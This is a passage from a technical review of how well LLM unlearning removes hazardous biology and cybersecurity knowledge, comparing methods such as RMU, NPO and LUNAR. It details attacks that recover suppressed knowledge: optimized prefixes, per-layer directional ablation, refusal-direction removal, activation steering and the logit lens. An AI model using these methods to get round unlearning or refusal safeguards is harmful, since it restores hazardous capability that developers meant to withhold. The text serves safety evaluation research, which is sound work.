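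The 53.9% is the most important of the three scores, because one sound recovery is enough to show that the knowledge remains. Diamant and colleagues write that no method should be able to recover truly unlearned knowledge. By that standard, RMU did not remove the knowledge from Zephyr, and Diamant and colleagues' score of 36.4% measures how well their search worked.

### Comparing families of methods

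Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used the same type of prefix search on twelve unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got nearly the opposite ranking from WMDP++. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, which push the model's predictions away from the original's, generally resisted the search better than methods that disrupt activations, such as RMU and representation rerouting, and ELM had almost no resistance.

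Damage may account for part of this reversal. In this study RMU kept an MMLU score of 60%, while NPO fell to 46%. NPO's written answers to WMDP questions were often malformed, and Fan and colleagues tentatively attribute the resistance of NPO-family methods to this loss of ability to generate text. RMU was also badly damaged in WMDP++, where it looked robust, but it was mostly intact in this study, where it looked vulnerable. The SimNPO result in WMDP++ doesn't fit this explanation, so damage is probably not the only factor.

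Extra training against attacks improved resistance for most methods, though not for RMU with latent adversarial training. Models that resisted prefixes also tended to resist retraining on the forget set, more than they resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. This could mean that some methods remove knowledge more thoroughly, but a badly damaged model might also be hard to restore with either prefixes or retraining.

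IDK+AP produced the most resistant of the models without extra training of this kind, and the prefix barely changed that model's score. The method trains a model to say "I don't know" to hazardous questions and to answer others normally. Training a model to claim ignorance gives little reason to think that the facts are gone from its weights, so its resistance to the prefix is poor evidence of removal. IDK+AP also had the worst overall balance between forgetting and general ability of the twelve.

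## Removing the direction that unlearning added

An optimized prefix probably works by keeping the model from detecting a hazardous subject. Directional ablation lets the model detect the subject, then subtracts from its activations the direction that unlearning trained it to add. If the score returns to its level before unlearning, the model still contained the knowledge and the added direction was blocking it.

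### How directional ablation works

The technique comes from research on refusal. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that chat models rely on a single direction in their activations to refuse harmful requests, and that removing that direction makes them comply. Using the technique to test unlearning takes four steps.

1. Record the activations at a given layer under two conditions. These can be the original and the unlearned model on the same hazardous prompts, or one model on hazardous and harmless prompts.
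2. Average the activations in each condition and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the difference in means.
3. Divide this difference by its own length to get a unit vector r.
4. Run the unlearned model, replacing each activation h with h − (h·r)r.

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, so the last step leaves an activation with no component in that direction.

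A toy case with three numbers per activation makes this concrete. Suppose the original model's activation is (1, 2, 0) and r is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Unlearning adds 6r, which is (0, 3.6, 4.8), so the activation becomes (1, 5.6, 4.8). To ablate r, the tester first computes

h·r = 5.6 × 0.6 + 4.8 × 0.8 = 7.2

and then subtracts 7.2r, which is (0, 4.32, 5.76). That leaves (1, 1.28, −0.96).

The ablated activation is at a distance of 1.2 from the original, compared with 6 before ablation. It still differs because ablation removes the whole component along r, including the 1.2 that was there before unlearning added 6.

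*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) proposes removing the component along r, then adding back the average component from prompts where the behaviour is absent. In the toy case, if that average is 1.2, this correction restores (1, 2, 0) exactly. The paper's experiments were on refusal, not unlearning. One recurrent model produced nonsense after plain ablation but coherent text with the correction. Ablating the right direction can therefore still fail because it removes something the model needs.

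The toy case exaggerates this problem, because two vectors in three dimensions often overlap a good deal. Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly every other direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the directions that models use to represent concepts. An activation typically has only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along a random direction. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, so removing that vector should do the model very little harm. The direction that a method such as NPO adds isn't random, so it may overlap with ones the model needs.

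### The first test on RMU

Arditi and Chughtai applied this test to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B in an investigation that took a few days. To explain the jump in activation size at RMU's target layer, they compared the unlearned and original models at the last token of hazardous prompts. They extracted one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, then removed both together throughout the model.

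With the direction removed, the model mostly answered hazardous prompts in fluent sentences again instead of gibberish, and its activations became more like the original model's. But its answers sometimes differed from the original's. On one biology question that the original model had answered, the ablated model said that no answer was known.

Ablation recovered about 71% of the gap on WMDP biology (roughly 24 percentage points) and about 45% on cybersecurity (roughly 7 points). Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works at two levels. The shallow part adds a large vector to the residual stream, which ablation can remove. The deeper part is whatever keeps the remaining knowledge inaccessible after ablation.

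They suggest a mechanism for the deeper part. Each neuron in a transformer layer reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. RMU's training changed only what the neurons write. A neuron that used to write something useful in response to hazardous text may now write junk instead. Subtracting the junk would not bring back the neuron's old contribution, because training has overwritten the weights that produced it. If this is right, RMU did remove some knowledge, but their preliminary experiments on the idea were inconclusive.

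### One direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues modified the method by computing a separate direction at every layer. They compared each unlearned model with the original on the multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP texts. They call their method orthogonalization. The table gives percentage scores before and after ablation, without the chat template.

| Model | WMDP biology | Gap recovered | MMLU (biology model) | WMDP cybersecurity | Gap recovered | MMLU (cyber model) |
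|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 → 64.7 | 101% | 57.1 → 57.3 | 27.7 → 41.6 | 93% | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 → 45.1 | 45% | 52.1 → 45.6 | 32.7 → 23.4 | none | 55.2 → 25.6 |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 → 50.7 | 62% | 49.7 → 46.7 | 33.5 → 36.9 | 37% | 55.0 → 53.2 |

The RMU model's biology score reached 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 54.2% when the test used a single direction. Prompt format made little difference. With the chat template, the RMU model scored 63.0% and the original scored 63.5%.

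This weakens the claim that RMU has a deeper effect, at least one that this score can detect. A better version of the same test recovered the knowledge that Arditi and Chughtai could not reach. Neurons may still have lost some of their old contributions, but the loss did not visibly change the total score. A small deeper effect could still exist if the ablated model missed some questions that the original got right and correctly answered about as many that the original missed. Comparing the two models question by question would settle this.

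Further tests by Łucki and colleagues suggest why the number of layers matters. Ablating only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU trained, recovered everything, while ablating at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. Removing the direction after layer 7 can't undo its earlier effects, because layers 6 and 7 have already processed input that an earlier layer disturbed. A single direction measured at one layer and removed at every layer may also fit the other layers badly. The two studies also drew their directions from different prompts, so the layers may not explain the whole difference.

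RMU trains the model toward an activation consisting of the scaled random vector and nothing else. In the toy case, a model that reached this target would have the activation (0, 3.6, 4.8), and ablation would leave (0, 0, 0), with no information for the later layers to use. Since ablation fully restored the score, RMU evidently fell well short of the target, adding a large vector to the original activation but leaving most of that activation intact.

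### Partial recovery from NPO

Ablation recovered 45% of the NPO model's biology gap, but its MMLU score fell by 6.5 points. Łucki and colleagues count NPO's resistance to ablation as one sign of deep unlearning. However, ablation recovered just 62% of the gap in the DPO model, which was trained only to refuse and almost certainly still has the knowledge, so the test evidently misses a good deal of knowledge that is present. NPO's recovery was only modestly lower than DPO's, and ablation did more damage to the NPO model's general ability, which probably lowered its biology score as well.

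On cybersecurity, the full ablation damaged the NPO model so badly that its MMLU score fell to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Its WMDP score of 23.4% is therefore not evidence about its cybersecurity knowledge. When the researchers ablated at layer 15 alone, the model kept its general ability, scoring 55.4% on MMLU, and its WMDP score rose from 32.7% to 35.0%. With the chat template, the reported ablation also left MMLU intact and raised the WMDP score by three points. These gains are small, but unlearning had lowered the WMDP score by only about 10 points.

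Without an MMLU score taken during the ablation, a reader could easily mistake the 23.4% for evidence that the unlearning had withstood the test. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) has since applied the per-layer test beyond hazardous knowledge, to models trained to stop producing toxic text, and describes it as removing the offset that unlearning introduced. That description is fair for RMU but fits NPO less well, because the direction in NPO seems to include things the model needs.

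### Whether the direction could supply the answers

A tester who uses the original model to find the direction brings outside information into the test. A direction of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,000 bits, far more than the 1,500 or so that Feng and colleagues estimated for an optimized prefix, so its size doesn't rule out a leak. The better argument against a leak is that the direction is an average over many prompts, found without the benchmark's answers. Two experiments also test for a leak more directly.

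In the first test, Łucki and colleagues found directions without using the original model. They compared the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text from either Wikitext or MMLU questions. For RMU, this raised the biology score to 52.5% with Wikitext and 54.6% with MMLU, closing about 66% and 72% of the gap. Since the test used nothing from the original model, whatever the RMU model used to answer was in its own weights. For NPO, the Wikitext comparison reached 49.4%, slightly more than the researchers got when they used the original model.

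The RMU model also lost some general ability. Its MMLU score fell to 52.4% when the Wikitext direction was removed and to 53.7% when the MMLU direction was removed, but removing the direction taken from the original model barely changed the score. Hazardous and harmless texts differ in subject as well as in whether they trigger the suppression, so removing a direction that separates them probably also removes some ordinary biology.

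The second experiment, by Dang and colleagues, tested whether directions computed from one WMDP subject could restore scores on the other. They built versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity by adding a chosen vector to the activations. Directions computed from biology questions raised these models' cybersecurity scores from 25–27% to 40–42%, against 43.3% for the original model. Directions computed from cybersecurity questions raised the biology scores to 62–64%, against 63.9% for the original. These directions can't have supplied the biology answers, because they were computed from questions about a different subject.

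One would expect this transfer when unlearning pushes both subjects towards the same vector. The public RMU model has a separate vector for each subject, so removing a direction found with one subject might recover less knowledge of the other.

### Adding a vector and taking one away

The models built by Dang and colleagues also show when ablation works and when it doesn't. The researchers used two opposite methods of unlearning. Representational addition trains the model to add a large multiple of a chosen vector to its original activations on hazardous text. Representational ablation trains the model to subtract a multiple of each activation's own component along the vector. The vector was either random or represented truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

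The table gives WMDP biology scores, in per cent, before and after the per-layer ablation test. The original model scored 63.9%.

| Chosen vector | Unlearning by addition | Unlearning by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 → 62.8 | 60.5 → 61.4 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 → 62.8 | 39.8 → 54.4 |
| Sentiment | 26.5 → 63.8 | 38.8 → 50.7 |
| Refusal | 26.2 → 62.5 | 48.3 → 60.6 |

When unlearning had added a vector, the test recovered at least 96% of the gap, whether the vector was meaningful or random, and MMLU scores rose slightly. The optimized prefix that Łucki and colleagues designed recovered 26% to 41% of the gap on these models, so a tester who tried only prompts would have missed most of the knowledge.

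Where unlearning had subtracted a component, recovery was mostly partial: 61% of the gap for truthfulness, 47% for sentiment and 79% for refusal. With the random vector, this kind of unlearning had barely worked, so there was little to recover. The formula suggests why recovery was partial. The training target subtracted between 40 and 120 times the component, which made it large and negative rather than zero. In the toy case, a factor of 40 would turn a component of 1.2 into −46.8. Ablation sets the component to zero, which removes the distortion but does not restore the original 1.2, which later layers may have used to answer questions.

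Marshall and colleagues propose a correction that puts an average value back, which might recover more from these models, but Dang and colleagues report only the test without it. A model that has lost a component of its activations at one layer may still have the facts. Fine-tuning on only five texts from the biology forget set raised the truthfulness version's score from 39.8% to 63.8%, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still there.

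Changing activations alone can also produce the usual signs of unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves Zephyr-7B's weights unchanged and redirects its activations as it runs. The WMDP cybersecurity score falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU falls from 58.9% to 58.1%. On these two benchmarks the result looks as good as RMU's, although the weights still contain all the original knowledge.

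### Six versions of Llama-3

Most of these results come from Zephyr-7B. A short, informal project from 2026 repeated the test on six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP biology. The versions used RMU, NPO, RMU with ILU, NPO with ILU, gradient difference, and IDK+AP. ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

The directions again came from the average difference between the original and unlearned models on forget-set prompts. As controls, the study removed a direction built in a matching way and several random ones. None of these brought back a significant amount of knowledge, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the recoveries. The earlier work on RMU had not reported this control. The original Llama-3 scored 73.2%.

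| Method | Gap recovered | Before ablation (%) | Best score after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| RMU with ILU | 61% | 34.3 | 57.9 |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| IDK+AP | 19% | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| Gradient difference | none confirmed | 26.4 | – |
| NPO with ILU | none confirmed | 27.2 | – |

MMLU scores stayed about the same during the ablations. For the four methods other than the two RMU versions, the study tried 16 configurations and reported the best one. Choosing the best of 16 could add about two points by luck, which is small compared with NPO's gain of 30 points but a sizable part of IDK+AP's gain of seven.

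The RMU result is close to the 71% that Arditi and Chughtai found, and well short of the full recovery by Łucki and colleagues. Much of the knowledge that the ablation didn't recover was probably still in the weights. When the author fine-tuned the same RMU model on school mathematics problems, it scored 69.5%, 16 points higher than with the ablation. Because those problems contain no virology, the extra points can't have come from the training data.

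NPO resisted recovery less well here than its reputation for deep unlearning would suggest. Fan and colleagues had found that NPO versions of the same Llama model generally resisted optimized prefixes, yet removing a direction recovered nearly two-thirds of the gap. But this NPO model writes incoherent text whatever the prompt, so it is less clear how much its better choice of letters shows about recovered knowledge. The study also graded some of the models' written answers and found that many did not support the letter chosen.

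The two failures are hard to interpret. The gradient-difference model scored 24.9% on MMLU before any ablation, which is about chance, so it was already failing at every subject and ablation had no working model to restore. The version of NPO with ILU kept an MMLU score of about 55% but wrote incoherent text. Its biology score rose to 44.3% after the fine-tuning on mathematics, although the author attributes this to a change in which answer letter scores highest rather than to recovered knowledge.

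These results are tentative because they come from a single author and cover only six models from one family. They are most useful as a sign that the recovery from RMU was not specific to Zephyr.

### The refusal direction is a different direction

The same study tested whether unlearned models were only refusing to share what they knew. If so, removing the direction that produces ordinary refusals should bring the knowledge back. The term "refusal directions" suggests this idea. Łucki and colleagues use it for the directions they remove, even in the RMU model, which answers with gibberish.

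For the test to be valid, the author first had to find a direction in each model that controlled refusal, and checked this on harmful requests that weren't used to find it. Only the version of RMU with ILU passed. Removing the direction cut its refusal rate from 98% to zero.

The model's WMDP score did not improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing the unlearning direction from this model had recovered 61% of the gap, so the model still had the knowledge, but the mechanism hiding it was separate from the one that made the model refuse. A jailbreak that only defeats refusals would therefore not recover the knowledge, at least in this model.

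The results for the other five models were inconclusive. In the plain RMU version, removing the candidate direction reduced refusals only partly. The original Llama-3 refused 98% of harmful requests, but the IDK+AP version already complied with most of them, so it had little refusal left to remove. The remaining three models wrote text too broken to judge. One valid case isn't enough to show that unlearning and refusal are always separate, and they clearly overlap in a model like the DPO version of Zephyr, which was trained to refuse hazardous questions.

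### LUNAR and replies of "I don't know"

LUNAR is an unlearning method designed to avoid the gibberish that models produce after RMU. It retrains a single weight matrix in one layer so that activations on forget-set prompts move to a region where the model outputs a statement that it lacks the information. The LUNAR paper reported that the method withstood several tests by people with access to the weights.

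A second informal study applied LUNAR to Llama-2-7B, using a collection of synthetic legal contracts as the forget set. The unlearned model answered about 5% of the questions on them correctly. With both the original and the unlearned weights at hand, the author found that the change in the matrix was close to what mathematicians call rank one. Such a change has the form

ΔW = s·u·vᵀ

where s is a number and u and v are unit vectors. For any input x, the changed matrix adds s(v·x)u to its output. The vector v determines how strongly the change responds to a given input, but whatever the input, the addition lies along u. This is almost exactly the toy case, and removing u should undo nearly all of it. The share of correct answers rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

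The author then repeated the test without the original model, comparing prompts that the unlearned model declined with prompts it answered. The resulting direction was almost parallel to the first (cosine similarity 0.988), but the share of correct answers reached only 0.45. Removing more or less of the component than the best setting produced garbled text or fluent wrong answers. A tester who finds the right direction but removes the wrong amount could therefore mistakenly conclude that the facts were gone.

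The contracts are invented, the facts are narrow, and unlearning changed only one layer, so knowledge of a real field such as virology may be harder to recover this way. The experiment still clearly shows that a model can output polite statements of ignorance while its weights hold every fact in question.

### When the change has no single direction

If removing one direction per layer restores the score while removing control directions has no effect, the unlearned weights still held the knowledge. The result also shows that the model suppressed this knowledge by shifting its activations in much the same way on every hazardous prompt, so removing the same directions could reverse the shift for all of them.

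This method can also fail because the difference in means captures only the part of the change that hazardous prompts share. Suppose unlearning moves the activations for half of the prompts by 6 along r and the other half by 6 in the opposite direction. The average change is zero, so the tester finds no direction to remove, although every activation has moved. If the activation for each prompt moves in a different direction, removing any single direction will not be enough, however the tester finds it.

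Some unlearning methods don't give hazardous prompts a common direction that could be removed. MLP Breaking, for example, trains a layer's outputs on hazardous text to be at right angles to the original outputs, and many different directions meet that condition. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it with the split that Deeb and Roger designed, in which the fine-tuning data contain none of the facts in the test. Unlearning lowered the score on WMDP cybersecurity from 57.6% to 27.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 55.8%, so almost all of the knowledge had survived unlearning. Nobody has reported trying directional ablation on this model. It would not be surprising if ablation failed to recover the knowledge, but that would not be evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

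A change can also be spread across layers. When Łucki and colleagues ablated the direction at only one layer of the NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr, the biology score never rose above about 38%, far below the score from ablating it at every layer. They infer that all the layers can detect hazardous input to some extent. The score also depends on how the direction is found. When they used the main axis of variation in the activations instead of the difference in means, the RMU model scored 53.7% with the chat template and only 34.1% without it.

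Xiao and colleagues studied how the change from unlearning is distributed within a layer. They split the activations on forget-set text into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the few dominant components, and fine-tuning soon reversed those changes, often by more than 90%. Changes along the many minor components were much more durable, so their method targets those components.

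The new method made little difference on its own. The RMU version rose to 53.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 54.6% without the method. It did much better when combined with an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training updates. The MLP Breaking version rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% when both were used.

This evidence comes from fine-tuning, but it also matters for ablation. A method that deliberately spreads its changes over many minor directions leaves little for a one-direction test to remove, so a model could pass the test because of how it was built. Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't establish that the facts are gone either. The paper's theory attributes this resistance mainly to how slowly fine-tuning reverses the changes. In its approximation, fine-tuning reverses a share 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of a change after T steps, where σ² is the variance along the component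 and c is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse by the same share. The paper also includes an argument that fine-tuning can't reliably rebuild the minor components at all, because the updates along them average out. Both arguments are about how hard the change is to reverse, and either could be true of a model that still has the knowledge.

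A tester could remove several directions from each layer instead of one. But each additional removal may also take out something the model uses, and in the NPO cybersecurity model, removing one direction per layer already reduced MMLU accuracy to chance.

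## Adding a steering vector and reading intermediate layers

Directional ablation removes an obstacle that unlearning put in the activations, while activation steering adds a vector meant to reactivate the forgotten subject. Steering adds the same vector whatever the activation already contains, but ablation subtracts more the further the activation extends along the chosen direction. Steering makes most sense when unlearning has weakened the link between a name and the facts about it, because the signal may then be too faint to decide the answer, and unlearning may not have added a direction that ablation could remove.

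A tester can also read the activations layer by layer, without changing them, to check whether the right answer appears partway through the model and disappears before the output. Ordinary questioning can't detect this because it uses only the last layer's prediction.

### Steering with anonymous questions

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, made a steering vector out of the question itself. For a question about Harry Potter, they also wrote versions with unrelated names in place of his. They ran the question and its anonymous versions through the model and recorded the activations just before the first word of the answer. The vector is

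s = h(Q) − h̄(Q*)

where h(Q) is the activation for the real question at a chosen layer and h̄(Q*) is the average over the anonymous versions. The subtraction cancels what the versions have in common, such as their grammar, and leaves what is specific to Harry Potter.

They then multiply s by a number c and add it at the same layer, for the first token of the answer only. Since the vector goes back in where they measured it, the steered activation is

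h(Q) + c·s = (1 + c)·h(Q) − c·h̄(Q*).

This kind of steering amplifies whatever distinguishes the real question from its anonymous versions. Suppose, as a simplification, that each candidate answer's score depends linearly on the activation. "Ron" scores 1.0 for the real question and 0.4 for the anonymous ones, while a common name scores 1.5 for both. With c = 2, Ron's score becomes 3 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2, and the common name's stays at 1.5. If the activations contain no information about the link between Harry and Ron, Ron scores the same for both kinds of question and steering doesn't change his score.

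A success is easy to interpret because the vector comes from the question and some unrelated names, so it can't supply the answer. A failure may only mean that the activations at that layer contained no information about the answer.

### Where steering worked and where it failed

For each question about Harry Potter, Seyitoğlu and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers and counted how often the correct one appeared. They wanted the correct answer to become the most common, because somebody without the answer key could then pick it out. Using that as the goal avoids the practical objection to leak@k.

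To measure this, they scored each sampled answer by the frequency of its most common word, excluding words such as "the". They computed the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

| Model | Unlearned material | Questions | Effect of steering |
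|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harry Potter | 62 | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 (original model: 0.98) |
| Phi-1.5 | Two invented authors from TOFU | 40 | Correct answers as rare as before, or rarer, on almost every question |
| GPT2-XL | Single facts, each replaced with a false one | 20 | False answer less likely, true answer not recovered |

The Harry Potter result closes 74% of the gap in AUC, which is good evidence that the model had kept much of the knowledge. It doesn't mean the model answered 92% of the questions correctly. Questions the model often answers correctly supply most of the correct samples, so they weigh more heavily in the AUC. On a few questions, steering made the correct answer rarer.

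The GPT2-XL model had been edited with ROME, a method that changes one fact at a time. Steering made the false answer less likely and spread the probability more evenly over other tokens. In two examples the true answer was among the more likely tokens, but Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute this to the names in the questions. A Korean name makes Korean a likely answer for the person's mother tongue, whether or not the model contains any information about that person.

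They suspect that steering works on broad subjects but not on narrow ones. A model can connect Harry Potter to his best friend through their school, their adventures and many articles, whereas it learned an invented author's birthplace from a sentence or so. That is plausible, but the three tests also used different models and unlearning methods, so they can't show that breadth made the difference. The two failures also aren't good evidence that the facts are gone.

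*Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how much the outcome depends on the kind of steering. Its steering method barely worked on a Harry Potter model, which kept inventing details, such as naming a different author instead of J. K. Rowling. The paper concludes that changing activations alone can't correct such answers, but the rise in AUC from 0.75 to 0.92 suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

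### Steering on WMDP

Seyitoğlu and colleagues did not test any model on WMDP, and their method might well backfire on RMU. In an RMU model, the difference between the activations for a hazardous question and those for a harmless version of it probably consists largely of the vector that RMU adds, so adding that difference would make the disturbance worse. Łucki and colleagues used a similar difference to find the direction to remove.

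*Watch the Weights* reports that steering the RMU version of Zephyr-7B turned nonsense into coherent answers and recovered 76.9% of the original performance on WMDP biology and 38.6% on cybersecurity, with little effect on MMLU. These percentages are probably shares of the lost score or of the score above chance. They can't be shares of the original accuracy, because 38.6% of the original cybersecurity score would be about 16%, well below the score from guessing. Under either of the probable readings, the steered model scored around 55% on biology, close to the score with the optimized prefix.

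This result may be closer to ablation than to reactivating a subject. The directions in the paper's example appear from their labels to belong to layers 5 and 6, two of the three layers that RMU trained, so steering there probably cancels what unlearning added.

Chen and colleagues ran a different test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They changed each activation h to

h + λ·U·Uᵀ·h

where the columns of U are a few directions chosen to match the way each method suppresses knowledge. The product U·Uᵀ·h is the part of the activation that lies along those directions, and λ sets the strength. A positive λ enlarges that part. With λ = −1, the same formula would remove it, which is directional ablation along several directions at once.

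The table gives the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, which was 60.0% for the original model. The gap recovered is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | WMDP before the test (%) | Points regained | Gap recovered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 37.3 | 4.9 | 21% | −17.3 |
| SCANS | 32.9 | 15.8 | 58% | +1.3 |
| SEGUE | 32.1 | 8.1 | 29% | −3.7 |
| ST²U | 29.3 | 1.2 | 4% | −1.9 |

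The test recovered 21% of RMU's gap, which can't show that RMU removed anything. It recovered between 4% and 58% of the gaps for the other three methods, whose models had lost nothing because those methods never change the weights. The test also lowered the RMU model's MMLU score by 17 points, to about 34%. Chen and colleagues likewise describe RMU's low recovery as poor evidence of selective protection.

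The test of ST²U did not allow the attacker to switch off the method's corrections to the activations, which explains the result. The 1.2 points therefore measure how well those corrections work despite interference.

The choice of layer may matter too. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, which uses a form of steering to suppress knowledge, found that the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU. If it also matters for recovery, a tester who steers at only one layer could miss knowledge that steering at another layer would have recovered.

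### How the logit lens works

The logit lens reads activations without changing them. A transformer normally turns only its last activation into a prediction, by multiplying it by an output matrix that has one row for each token. The lens applies the same matrix to the activation after an earlier layer. For WMDP, the tester compares four numbers at each layer ℓ, one for each answer letter k:

score(k) = wₖ · h_ℓ

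where wₖ is the row for that letter. (Implementations usually rescale h_ℓ first, as the model does before its own output.) The letter with the highest score is that layer's answer, and the tester can compute a benchmark accuracy for every layer.

If a model computes the right letter by layer 20 but later layers turn the reply into a refusal or a wrong letter, the lens would show the right answer that a test of the output would miss. Because the lens involves no training and supplies no information about the subject, consistently right answers at an intermediate layer are strong evidence that the weights hold the knowledge.

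Łucki and colleagues applied the lens after every layer of their four versions of Zephyr-7B. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent and reports the best layer for each model.

| Model | Output, no template | Best layer, no template | Output, with template | Best layer, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 34.7 |
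| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 50.7 |

(The paper's running text gives 56% for the DPO model, but both tables have lower figures. The order of the models is the same either way.)

Without the template, the lens recovered about 56% of the DPO model's gap. Much of the answer evidently forms inside this model before later layers suppress it, as expected from training that teaches a model to refuse. The lens found essentially nothing in the RMU model. The gain of 1.9 points is about the same as the original model's gain from choosing the best layer, and it disappears with the template.

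The NPO result is harder to interpret. The model's nine-point gain on biology without the template falls to two points with it. The lens test also added an instruction to answer with a letter, which probably shifted the scores by a few points. On cybersecurity, the NPO model's best layer scored 29.6%, below its ordinary output of 32.7%. With identical prompts, the best layer should score at least as high as the output, because the last layer's reading is the output itself. Part of the nine-point gain on biology may therefore also come from the added instruction.

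### Why RMU resists the lens but not ablation

RMU hides knowledge from the lens better than the other two methods do, but ablation recovered the RMU model's whole biology score. The locations of these two effects in the model explain the apparent conflict.

RMU's noise is already present after layer 7, the last layer it trained. In the original Zephyr, the lens can read correct answers from layer 19. The layers in between normally help turn the question into an answer, but in the RMU model they receive a disturbed activation and the answer never forms, so there is none for the lens to read at layer 19 or later. Ablation removes the disturbance early enough for the later layers to produce the answer as usual.

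Reading a later layer doesn't avoid the noise, because by then the model has mixed it with the other information in the activations. At layer 7, the tokens from the first hazardous word onwards still have very similar activations, but by layers 20 and 31 the cosine similarity has settled at around 0.3 across the prompt. The later layers have changed every activation considerably, and the damage is no longer a simple vector shared by the tokens.

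Łucki and colleagues write that unlearning methods remove knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. That is a fair description of the residual stream on these prompts, but the stream holds only what the model computes for a given input, so a fact can remain in the weights without entering the stream. The lens can't distinguish such a fact from one that is gone, and neither can a trained probe, as Jang and colleagues' results for ELM showed.

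Two more findings make the lens's failures weak evidence. First, the lens can't reliably read the answers from the original model before layer 19 either, although those layers must contribute to the answers. They may represent information in a form that the output matrix doesn't pick up. Second, the best layer in the DPO model still fell 18 points short of the original, although the DPO model almost certainly kept its knowledge. A tester could learn more by applying the lens while ablating a direction, to find the layer at which the answer returns.

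### Predicting recovery from the shape of activations

Steering and the lens are both ways to bring out particular answers. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a model's activations have a consistent pattern for a whole subject. It uses the difference vectors from Seyitoğlu and colleagues' steering method, each of which is the activation for a question minus the activation for an anonymized version of it, but does not add them to the model's activations. The premise is that the vectors for different questions about a subject should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The paper calls this scattering fragmentation.

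One of their measures splits the questions into ten batches, averages the vectors in each batch and scales each average to length one. Fragmentation is then the mean squared distance between pairs of these directions:

D = 2 − 2c̄

where c̄ is their average cosine similarity. Ten identical directions give 0, and ten at right angles give 2.

To check the measure, Peleg and colleagues compared questions about Harry Potter with questions about TOFU's invented authors in ten models that had not undergone unlearning. The Harry Potter vectors were less fragmented in every model. In Llama-3-8B, the values were 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for TOFU, but in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen they were nearly equal, at 1.12 and 1.15.

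Knowledge may not be the only reason for this separation. The Harry Potter questions share a small cast, so the anonymous versions repeat the same few substitutions. The TOFU questions were a random sample from 200 authors, each with a different substitute name, so their vectors might scatter even if the model could answer questions about every author well. Comparing one real author with one invented author would be a fairer check.

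They then tested whether fragmentation after unlearning predicts how much knowledge an attack recovers. They applied gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with an added retain term, and RMU to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The subjects to unlearn were Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare. They ran four attacks on nearly all 45 combinations of method, model and subject. For each attack, the table gives the strongest rank correlation they report between a measure of spread and the attack's success. Entropy here is higher when vectors spread over more directions.

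| Attack | Measure of spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Distance between batch directions | −0.51 |
| Activation steering | Entropy of the difference vectors | +0.48 |
| Optimized suffix | Entropy of the ordinary activations | +0.45 |
| Membership inference (judging from probabilities whether the model trained on a text) | None significant | – |

More fragmentation was associated with less recovery through context but more recovery through steering and optimized suffixes. For suffixes, a measure based on cosine similarity had a slightly stronger correlation than entropy, at −0.51. This measure falls as fragmentation rises, so its negative correlation also links more fragmentation to more recovery. Peleg and colleagues suggest that context needs one coherent direction, while the other two attacks can exploit a more scattered representation, but they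 note that they have not tested this explanation.

Their own layer-by-layer results make it harder to accept. At layer 29, one measure of fragmentation had a correlation of −0.85 with the success of optimized suffixes, the reverse of the overall relation. That correlation comes from only 11 runs and is the strongest among many combinations of layer and measure, so it may be partly luck. Still, the sign of the correlation can change with the layer and the measure as well as with the attack.

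The context result is the most reliable of the set. In a check restricted to the 26 or 27 runs where unlearning had worked without much damage, it was the only result that was both statistically significant and stable when any one run was left out. But worked examples barely raised the scores for any method or model, so the correlation mostly ranks models by small differences. A correlation of −0.51 also leaves too many exceptions for a tester to judge a single model by its fragmentation.

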